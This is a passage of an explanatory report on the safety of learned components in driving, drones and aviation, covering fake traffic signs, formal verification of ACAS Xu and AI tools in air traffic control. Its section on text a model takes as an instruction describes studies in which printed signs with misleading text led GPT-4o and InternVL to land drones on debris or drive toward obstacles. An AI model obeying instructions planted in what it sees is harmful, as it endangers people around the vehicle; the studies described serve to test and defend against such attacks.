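Their prediction about fake signs has held up better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce pictures that pass for advertising logos or street art but that sign-recognition software reads as a stop sign or speed limit. The pictures had an average success rate of 83.3 percent in physical tests across different distances, angles and lighting, and 97 percent on the sign recognition of two commercial cars. In a simulation of a complete driving system, they caused an unnecessary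 emergency stop every time.

The effect of a false reading depends on how the rest of the car uses it. If the car only displays the sign on the dashboard, the driver sees a wrong symbol, but if it brakes in response on a fast road, the vehicle behind may hit it.

### Text that a model takes as an instruction

Some newer experimental drones and vehicles use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs text. Developers hope that its general knowledge will help in situations missing from the training data. But a model that can read a sign may also treat its text as an instruction, so an attacker could use plain words instead of a hidden pattern.

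In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL, on three tasks: choosing a roof for an emergency landing, finding a particular police car from a drone, and deciding how a car should proceed. They added signs with misleading text to the images and counted how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The table gives these rates, in percent, for images the researchers had not used when designing the signs.

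| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0 | 71 | 22 | 52 |
| Finding a car | 0 | 91 | 15 | 67 |
| Driving | 2 | 82 | 33 | 51 |

InternVL gave the dangerous answer a third of the time with no sign present, so its driving result is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o did better on unaltered images but was easier to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. If they are right, greater capability alone will not make models safer in this respect, though the experiment does not cover any model from 2026.

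In a flight simulator, a drone guided by GPT-4o always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. After the researchers put a sign on the debris-covered roof saying it was safe, the drone went there in 92 percent of runs. They also printed signs for a test in which a second robot blocked a small robot car in a hallway. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in 4 percent of cases. This rose to 88 percent with a sign on the other robot and 93 percent with a sign beside the path. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that the car could collide if it moved forward, then cited the sign as evidence that going forward was safe.

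The hallway tests by Burbano and colleagues differed greatly from driving on a road. They used general-purpose models rather than ones trained for driving, and no full-size car. The attacker also knew the instructions the developers had given the model. Some signs failed. GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, although the attack succeeded when the same word appeared in different colours. Other experiments were even less physically realistic. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) inserted the text directly into the robot's observations, as if its camera had read every word perfectly, so the success rates it reports are upper limits. A car with a separate emergency brake that responds to obstacles might also stop regardless of the model's output.

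Telling the model to ignore all writing would not solve the problem, because drivers need to read signs. In edited street scenes from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement and drove on past a sign that read "Road Closed". Under the proposed remedy, an attacker must also fool a check on whether the text is relevant and agrees with the rest of the scene. For example, the check rejects a message declaring a roof safe if there are people on it.

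### Why not just remove the sign?

Anyone who wants cars to run a stop sign can take it down. Removing the sign requires no knowledge of neural networks, works on every make of car, and endangers human drivers as well. On the evidence from production cars, it is also far more reliable than stickers. For an attack on a single sign, the learned component therefore adds little new danger. A detailed map that includes the stop sign would help against both removal and stickers, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that most brands' sign recognition uses anything except the camera.

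The objection is weaker when people do not recognize the attack. Drivers notice a missing sign at a familiar junction, and someone reports it. They can still read a stickered sign, and it looks like ordinary vandalism, so it may stay up for weeks. With the fake signs made by Ma and colleagues, there is no real sign to remove or repair. If a car brakes for a logo that only software classifies as a stop sign, the human drivers behind it get no warning, whereas they would see an ordinary counterfeit stop sign and stop for it too.

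Fooling cars with a pattern is also easier to repeat than removing signs, which requires a visit to each one. A pattern that fools one car is likely to fool others with the same software, much as Waymo's cars repeated one another's mistakes at closed freeway lanes. The attacker can print it many times or put it on the back of a truck. The manufacturer can send one update to every car, but it has to learn of the attack first, and the RobustBench record gives little reason to expect that retraining would stop the next pattern.

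Misleading text can lead a model to drive towards an obstacle it has already recognised, which removing a sign cannot do.

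## A neural network that tells aircraft how to avoid collisions

Formal verification, unlike testing, covers every input in a stated range. Researchers have applied it most thoroughly to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, the planned successor to the TCAS equipment that large commercial aircraft must carry.

ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to formal proof because its networks are small, their inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, and engineers already had a table of the advice they wanted the networks to give.

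### From a table to 45 networks

Every second, ACAS Xu gives its own aircraft one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The choice depends on seven quantities. Five describe the encounter seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

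The original design had no learned component. Engineers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They used dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to calculate a score for every advisory in every state, balancing the risk of collision against needless alerts. The scores were stored in a table. Even after the engineers thinned it out by a factor of 180, it held five scores for each of 120 million states and took up more than 2 gigabytes.

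The table of scores was too large for the computers already certified for aircraft, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table. Ordinary training got the scores nearly right but often changed the advice, because the best and second-best scores in a state can be very close. Where the table advised a turn, the network gave the same advisory only 72 to 74 percent of the time. When they put a heavier penalty on errors that could change the ranking, agreement rose to between 90 and 94 percent.

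The network needed 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size, but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the five remaining quantities as inputs and outputs five scores. The versions that other researchers later verified each have 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

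In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000 and the table had 1.47. An earlier set of small networks had 1.85, so the simulations exposed a loss of safety, which Julian and colleagues removed by changing the training. But they acknowledged that no number of simulations could guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

### How a proof works

A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property by searching for an input that violates it. If it finds one, the engineers have a concrete example of the fault. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

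The network is hard to verify because each of its units can behave in two ways. A unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The unit is therefore either "active" or "inactive", and it is linear in each case. If the case for every unit is known, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex algorithm solves quickly. But n undecided units can produce up to 2^n combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

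Take a network with one input x and two units. The first computes a = max(0, x), the second computes b = max(0, −x), and the output is y = a + b. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1 and engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. There are four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible x | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
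| Active | Active | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

None of the cases reaches 1.5, so the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1. The verifier can often skip most of the cases. If x is between 0.5 and 1, for example, the first unit is always active and the second always inactive, which leaves one case to solve.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a method that postpones splitting into cases for as long as it can. It allows some values to be temporarily wrong and repairs them one at a time. Suppose engineers want y to stay below 0.5 in the same small network when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex looks for a violation, meaning a y of at least 0.5:

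1. It starts with every value at 0. The output is too small, so it sets y to 0.5.
2. Since y must equal a + b, it sets a to 0.5.
3. The first unit now has an output of 0.5 and an input of 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so it sets the unit's input to 0.5.
4. That input is x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, as it should.

Every rule now holds, and x = 0.5 is a violation. Reluplex found it without splitting on either unit. In the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex split on a unit only after repairing that unit five times. Katz and colleagues found that after it had split on about a tenth of the units, the limits on the remaining values often settled the rest. They proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

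### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the network, including that it never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The distance to the intruder, ρ, is in feet, the intruder's direction θ and relative heading ψ are in radians, and the speeds v are in feet per second. The network's advisory is the one with the lowest score.

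Suppose an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and flying in nearly the opposite direction, with a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians. If the aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or faster and the intruder at 960 feet per second or faster, then the network's score for "clear of conflict" is higher than the lowest of its other four scores.

This property held in all 42 networks tested, and the proofs took 7.8 hours in total. A property about distant, much slower intruders was harder to prove. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in 4.6 days and ran out of time on the other four.

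The network also violated a property requiring it to output either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network gave neither advisory. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy between the network and the table in this situation, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

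A network can also fail a check because the property being checked is wrong. Reluplex found that 35 of 36 networks violated the rule that "clear of conflict" must never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

The proof of the head-on property shows that the network gives sensible advice at a moment when it is too late for the advice to help. At the speeds the property covers, two aircraft meeting head-on close at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. If both are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other, the usual definition of a near mid-air collision, whatever the network outputs.

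### Near-collisions in the closed loop

All ten properties concern a single run of the network, with one input and one output. In flight, each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's input a second later. Researchers need both the network and a model of how the aircraft moves to verify this closed loop.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) favoured the system by assuming that its sensors were perfect, that its aircraft followed every advisory instantly, and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They divided all possible near-collisions into 1.27 million groups and worked backwards from each, second by second, to see whether the aircraft could have reached it from a safe distance. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid before running the network to keep the number of inputs finite.

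They usually found a path to a near-collision in less than a minute. They then replayed such paths with the original networks, without rounding, and near-collisions still occurred.

In one encounter, a fast intruder came within range, about 10 nautical miles, and the network immediately commanded a turn, but its own aircraft was too slow to get clear. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. In a third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory jumped from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the end, as the intruder's direction changed from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input, which results from how the designers chose to represent the angle, a strong candidate for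 the cause.

Random simulation was much worse at finding these cases. It found about 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million encounters at constant altitude separation, nearly all between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. In 150 million such encounters, it found none in which the system's own aircraft flew faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

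The method also proved that the version with rounded inputs never has a near-collision when the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies only to the rounded version and only at those speeds, which are faster than an airliner normally cruises. At 964 feet per second, the original networks had a near-collision again.

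These results concern an early prototype and do not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. They also do not distinguish faults introduced by the compression from faults already in the table. A collision avoidance system can be worth having even if it sometimes fails, since some failures are unavoidable when a slow aircraft meets a fast one. Turning an aircraft back into danger is a different kind of failure, and an average over millions of encounters can hide it. The favourable assumptions strengthen the finding, because a real aircraft would also have sensor errors and delays.

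### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after nearly every operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit the rounding errors. It tested small image classifiers and a verifier that had proved, for certain images, that no slight change would alter the label.

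Researchers took 64 pictures and dimmed each one until the verifier could only just complete its proof. They then searched nearby for an image on which rounding would change the network's answer, using five standard ways of running the network on ordinary processors and graphics chips. In 82 of the 320 combinations, they found an image that the proof had ruled out. They succeeded on 32 of the 64 pictures with a fast method that rounds more coarsely, and on only eight with another method. Whether a proof about a network holds therefore depends on the software and chip that run it.

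The attack requires control of the input to about one part in ten million, so noisy flight sensors are unlikely to produce one by accident. Proving the property for a slightly larger range than needed gives some margin, but Jia and Rinard warn that this is not a guarantee. They suggest restricting the network to steps coarser than any rounding error. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues checked regularly that the accumulated error stayed small, but acknowledged that this did not make their proofs fully rigorous.

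### Verification in 2026

Proofs that took days in 2017 now take seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest in which the organisers run every team's verifier on hardware of equal cost. The ACAS Xu test covers 186 combinations of the ten original properties and the networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three of the 13 tools solved all 186, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. The properties held in 139 combinations and failed in 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of the combinations.

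The verifiers have bugs too. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 for at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample. False proofs are harder to catch than false alarms, because a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. In one test, ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while the winner reported 123. The test's designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so it is impossible to tell from the score whether the extra 77 proofs are sound. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such checks matter more as AI begins to write the verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written largely by Anthropic's Claude over two months and received no penalties.

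The winner's results show how different the tests on images are:

| Network | Parameters | What each property covers | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to one picture | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Changes to one picture | 0 | 36 | 9 |
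| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | Slight changes to one picture | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of one picture | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The designers of several tests deliberately left out easy cases, so these success rates are not typical. The difficulty of a proof depends more on how many units the verifier has to leave undecided than on the number of parameters. A small range of inputs leaves few units undecided, so a proof can succeed on a very large network if it covers only a small range. The last row is therefore only weak evidence that verifiers can already handle networks as large as those used for perception.

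Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate, as it did on RobustBench. For the same kind of small photographs, Ladner and colleagues report that a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2 steps in each colour value labels 83.5 percent correctly. For 66 percent, a verifier can prove that the network will still label them correctly after any such change. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57 and 35 percent.

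The contest's YOLO test covers finding objects as well as classifying them, but it replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. An image from a two-megapixel camera has about 740 times as many pixels. Work on verifying image networks continues. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks, which are widely used for vision.

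Verification of closed loops has also advanced, though on a small scale. One test in the contest concerns the stability of a controller for a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. A second network, trained to imitate the drone's motion, lets a verifier treat the controller and the drone as one network. The winner solved all 80 cases, proving 68 and refuting 12. The combined network has only 275 parameters, and the proofs apply to the imitated motion, which may differ from the real drone's.

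### Why "there is a pedestrian in this image" is hard to state

The main obstacle to proving a pedestrian detector safe is describing precisely which inputs a property covers, and faster verifiers would not remove it. For ACAS Xu, "an intruder straight ahead, flying towards us" becomes a few inequalities, because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A pedestrian detector takes pixel values as inputs. To describe all images that contain a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, an engineer would need a rule that correctly decides whether any given image contains one, and could then use that rule in place of the network.

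Researchers therefore usually prove only that the network's answer stays the same for every image very close to a photograph that a person has already labelled. This rules out some adversarial examples but covers hardly any of the variation on a street. Shifting the same scene sideways by one pixel can change the values along the edge of a dark coat against a bright wall by 100 steps or more, far outside a range of 2, and an image of a different pedestrian differs even more.

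Another approach describes changes in the world instead of changes in pixels. One test in the 2026 contest covers every image a camera could take as it moves slightly in an indoor scene. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A more ambitious approach adds a second network that draws the images. In one such test, the inputs are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The drawing network turns them into a picture, and another network estimates the distance from it. Engineers can then state a useful property, that the estimate must stay close to the true distance. The winner proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted 12. But the pictures are at most 64 by 64 pixels, and the proofs cover only scenes that the drawing network can produce, which may not include a person pushing a bicycle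 across a dark road. For perception, engineers therefore still need other evidence and safeguards, such as runtime monitors.

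## Learned tools in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Each controller handles a block of airspace called a sector. Between airports, aircraft usually have to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Controllers also agree with those in neighbouring sectors where and at what height each aircraft will cross the boundary.

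Controllers work minutes ahead of a possible collision, whereas ACAS Xu gives advice much closer to one. Controllers already have software that predicts flight paths and flags possible conflicts. But according to Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, no system in operation decides for them how to resolve a conflict. The closest system they found is ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol that is not yet in service and uses rules of thumb instead of machine learning.

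### Where learning comes in

Machine learning can help with several jobs around the controller's central decision.

| Tool | Example of a wrong output | Who or what could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, which turns radio messages into text and can enter instructions into the controller's display | The display shows 34,000 feet when the controller said 24,000 | The controller, or software that compares the entry with the aircraft's actual climb |
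| Trajectory and conflict prediction | The software misses two aircraft that will pass too close | The controller's own scan of the radar, a separate short-range alert, collision avoidance equipment on board |
| Arrival spacing, which recommends gaps between landing aircraft | The gap is too short, and an aircraft flies into the turbulent air behind the one ahead | The approach or tower controller, or the pilots, who can abandon the landing |
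| Cameras at a remote tower, where a controller watches an airport on screens in another building and a detector marks aircraft and vehicles | The detector misses a van on the runway | The controller watching the same pictures, ground radar if the airport has it, the pilots |

In each case, a person can intervene before the error causes an accident. This safeguard works better when that person has another source of information. A controller can compare a predicted path with the radar, but fog that hides a van from a remote tower's detector also hides it from the controller watching the screen.

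Average accuracy is a poor guide to a speech tool's safety because it counts a misheard greeting and a misheard runway number equally. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores language models on a measure that penalises dangerous misreadings more heavily. The best model reached 0.69 on this measure and most stayed below 0.6, although the models did well on a standard average. They worked from clean transcripts, so errors in recognising speech over a noisy radio would add to these errors.

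### A planning tool across the United States

In 2026 the United States put an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) into nationwide use to plan traffic, not to separate aircraft. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), SMART analyses airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, predicts congestion, and suggests other routes and departure times before aircraft take off. *MODERN SKIES* announced the contract with Air Space Intelligence on 22 June but does not specify which parts of the software are learned.

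The FAA began using SMART, an AI-supported air traffic tool, around Washington on 21 September. SMART combines about 200 data streams and makes recommendations that FAA staff must review. It does not control aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). In November the agency extended it to all 22 centres that handle traffic between airports. Lawmakers had sought a pause in the Washington rollout (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*).

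In roughly its first seven weeks, SMART contributed to new routes for 180 flights, fewer than four a day. On average, each flight took about 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). The time saved totals about 30 hours. To judge the quality of the advice, outsiders would also need to know how many recommendations staff rejected and how many accepted ones made congestion worse.

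If SMART underestimates how many aircraft will reach a sector at five o'clock, the controller there gets more traffic than planned. The controller can ask neighbouring sectors to hold aircraft back, so the error usually causes delay rather than danger. However, an overloaded controller is more likely to make mistakes.

On 13 November, a few days after the expansion, an outage halted about 4,000 flights. Officials blamed overloaded telecommunications switches and denied any link to SMART, but the Department of Homeland Security was still investigating, according to *FAA AI Tool Launches Days Before 4,000-Flight Ground Stop* (Blake, 2026). The timing alone is very weak evidence of a link.

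### Project Bluebird's trainee exam

While SMART advises people who plan traffic, Project Bluebird tests software that would do the controller's own job. The project is a partnership between NATS (the UK's main provider of air traffic control), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its researchers built a "digital twin", a simulation of British airspace in which a program called an agent instructs simulated aircraft.

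Carvell and colleagues gave two agents a version of the exam that NATS sets its trainee controllers. During a five-month basic course, trainees direct simulated traffic through an invented sector called Medway. They work through about 30 practice exercises and then take final exercises they have not seen. The researchers rebuilt the sector and the exercises in the digital twin. They graded the agents on four of the six skills NATS grades in trainees (safety, controlling, planning and coordination with other sectors). They left out radio communication, because the agents sent instructions as data, and personal qualities such as resilience after a mistake.

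The researchers checked the simulation by giving it instructions from real trainees and comparing the resulting flight paths with the college's recordings. In the three exam exercises, between 92 and 100 percent of the aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of the recorded path. The researchers checked the rest by hand to make sure the differences neither created nor removed a conflict.

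One agent, Hawk, follows rules that the researchers wrote after interviewing experts. The other, Falcon, represents each aircraft's route as a series of points and heights, and repeatedly adjusts them to find safe and efficient plans. Neither is a learned component, because nobody fitted its behaviour to data, but the same exam could be used to test a learned agent.

Each agent controlled three half-hour exercises while instructors watched and wrote reports. An assessor then graded each skill. Hawk's developers revised its rules and entered it again seven months later.

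| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

A candidate has to be satisfactory in every skill, so both agents failed. In the comments on safety, the assessor recorded no case in which either agent let two aircraft get closer than the minimum. The agents failed because they did not always *ensure* separation, as NATS teaches controllers to do. Ensuring separation means that the aircraft will stay apart even if the controller gives no further instruction and the wind or a pilot's response differs from the forecast. For Hawk, the assessor listed one unsafe instruction and six failures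 to ensure separation.

Suppose two aircraft are expected to pass 7 nautical miles apart if one of them turns on time. At 480 knots, that aircraft covers 4 miles in 30 seconds, so a pilot who turns half a minute late could bring the two within the 5-mile minimum. A well-trained controller first puts one aircraft 1,000 feet below the other so that separation no longer depends on the turn.

Both agents would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only losses of separation. A reinforcement learning agent that is penalized only when aircraft get too close in the simulator gains nothing by leaving a margin for events the simulator omits. Carvell and colleagues plan to turn the instructors' standards into numerical objectives, which would let developers reward agents for leaving such margins.

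The grades depend on human judgement, so the researchers checked whether instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recordings, some of trainees and some of agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, well above chance, and they agreed as closely about agents as about trainees. Some of Hawk's improvement may not carry over to other traffic, because both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises and its developers had read the assessor's comments on the first round.

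Bluebird's researchers also plan to run the digital twin alongside live traffic data, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026). This would expose agents to real traffic without giving them control of any aircraft.

### Language models that sound like controllers

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine language models as the controller in a radio conversation, using five kinds of prompt. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.31 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the model's wording matches a human controller's and gives identical text a score of 1.

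ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of two texts matches, so it is not an error rate. A safe instruction in different words can score low. But if the controller said "turn left heading two seven zero" and the model wrote "turn right heading two seven zero", the score would be 0.83, because five of the six words match in order.

When the researchers gave the models a sample transcript, eight of the nine matched the human controller's words more closely but did not score better with a judge, so they had picked up a controller's style without making better decisions. When the researchers supplied the true history of the conversation, every model's performance recovered, which indicates that earlier mistakes had been leading to later ones. The researchers recommend keeping current language models out of the control loop and using them to draft routine messages, to support training simulators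 or to screen recordings.

### The UK failure of August 2023

Conventional software can also fail badly in air traffic control. On 28 August 2023, one of the busiest days of the year, the system that prepares flight plans for British controllers stopped working. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority appointed an independent panel to find out why, and the authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) gives the panel's findings.

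That morning the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and had to find the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were missing from the airline's original plan. It then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL, and found a match in the original plan, where DVL referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace well before entering it.

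Because this was impossible, the software treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep false information from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too, all within about 20 seconds. Although the backup had its own power supply and room, it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so it protected against broken equipment but not against a programming error.

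The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this combination of circumstances. NATS had foreseen duplicate codes and covered them in the design requirements, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, omitted the necessary logic from the code. Testing by the two companies did not catch the omission.

Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software handled about 800 in a busy period. The faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue and stopped the system again each time engineers reconnected it. NATS did not ask the supplier for help until more than four hours after the failure. The supplier estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

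Flight restrictions lasted until 18:03, but some passengers did not get home until the end of the week. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 who arrived more than three hours late. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure.

### If the software had not stopped

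The failure was expensive but safe because someone had written a check for an impossible route. A learned tool doing the same job would normally produce an exit point for every plan, including this one, so other flights would have continued and hundreds of thousands of people would have travelled on time. But if the exit point was wrong, a controller would have seen a believable route that the pilot was not going to fly.

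Suppose such a tool gets one plan in 100,000 wrong (an invented figure). At 800 plans an hour, that is one wrong plan every 125 hours, or about every five days. No alarm flags the error. The controller may notice it when the aircraft turns away from the displayed route, but by then may have cleared another aircraft to climb into its path. The radar, the conflict alert and the equipment on board could still prevent a collision.

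An identical backup would be worse than none here, because it would produce the same wrong route and make it look confirmed. Rule-based checks would catch some errors, such as a route that leaves UK airspace before entering it, but not a wrong route that breaks no rule. Recovery would also start later. In 2023 the engineers knew almost at once that something had failed, but an occasional wrong route might look like a pilot's mistake until someone noticed a pattern.

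A controller can thoroughly check a tool's advice only by working out the answer independently, which takes away much of the time the tool was supposed to save. After months of good advice, controllers are likely to check less. Keeping track of the traffic is harder for controllers who only approve instructions a tool proposes than for those who still make most decisions themselves. Controllers also sometimes trust a tool too little, and ignore a correct warning because earlier ones were false.

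### European and American rules

In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The paper sorts AI into four levels according to the person's role. The air traffic examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

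| Level | What the AI does | Possible use in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Sorting recorded radio messages for research |
| 1 | Helps a person to analyse or decide | Flagging a conflict or suggesting a turn |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Sending routine instructions while a controller watches |
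| 3 | Operates with little or no human involvement in real time | Running a sector alone |

Under this scheme, SMART would be Level 1, and an agent like Hawk would be Level 2 or 3 if it were deployed.

Since developers cannot trace a network's parameters back to written requirements, EASA asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data, the training process and the finished component. The developer of a conflict predictor, for instance, would have to define the airspace and traffic it is meant for, show that the training data represent them, and test it on flights it was not trained on. After installation, the operator would monitor whether traffic still resembled the training data.

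EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the framework into the rules for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June 2026, EASA opened a consultation on a new version of its technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. In September, EASA still described both documents as proposals.

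The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours introducing AI gradually, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

Both agencies need a detailed standard that manufacturers can follow. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are drafting one together, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first edition covers only components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E. The draft applies only to level C and below, with equivalent limits for ground systems. It leaves out human factors and information security.

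The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 publication target. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, now lists a target of 31 December 2026. Separate reports on human factors and security have the same target, and one on reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

### Too strict or too weak?

The ceiling could keep out useful tools. A network like the ones in ACAS Xu would probably exceed it because of the harm a failure could do, even though researchers have proved some properties of such networks. Conventional assurance can also miss faults. The supplier of the British flight-plan system considered NATS's safety process among the most robust of any customer's, but the process did not catch the missing logic. EASA accepts that some AI applications reduce risk in ways that conventional methods cannot.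 A conflict predictor that finds some of the conflicts people miss would make flying safer even if it missed others, as long as controllers kept checking for conflicts themselves. If such tools work, delaying their use prolongs risks they could reduce.

The argument that the rules are too weak concerns how a tool gets its level. The level depends on how much harm a failure would do, which depends on whether a controller would catch the error. A developer who assumes the controller will catch it can justify a lower level, which requires less demanding evidence. The draft standard leaves out human factors, so it includes no test of that assumption.

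Before 2023, the CAA chose not to audit upgrades to the flight-plan system, partly because it expected a failure to have little effect on safety. That expectation proved correct for software that stopped when it met impossible data. An assessment of a tool that can produce believable errors also has to cover what happens when nobody notices them.

EASA suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Human review of a system like SMART probably would not meet that condition. A traffic manager can judge whether a recommendation looks sensible, but cannot repeat an analysis of 200 data streams. This limited review may be acceptable for planning hours ahead, since controllers still separate the aircraft. It would be much less acceptable for a tool that recommends turns and climbs to a controller with a minute to decide.

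A ceiling at level C is reasonable for now, because learned components have little operating history in aviation and only a few of them have proofs. The missing guidance on human factors is the more serious weakness, since the safety of an advisory tool depends heavily on people catching its errors. Regulators could require developers to insert wrong advice into simulator exercises like Bluebird's and count how often experienced controllers accept it.

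## Target recognition and autonomous weapons

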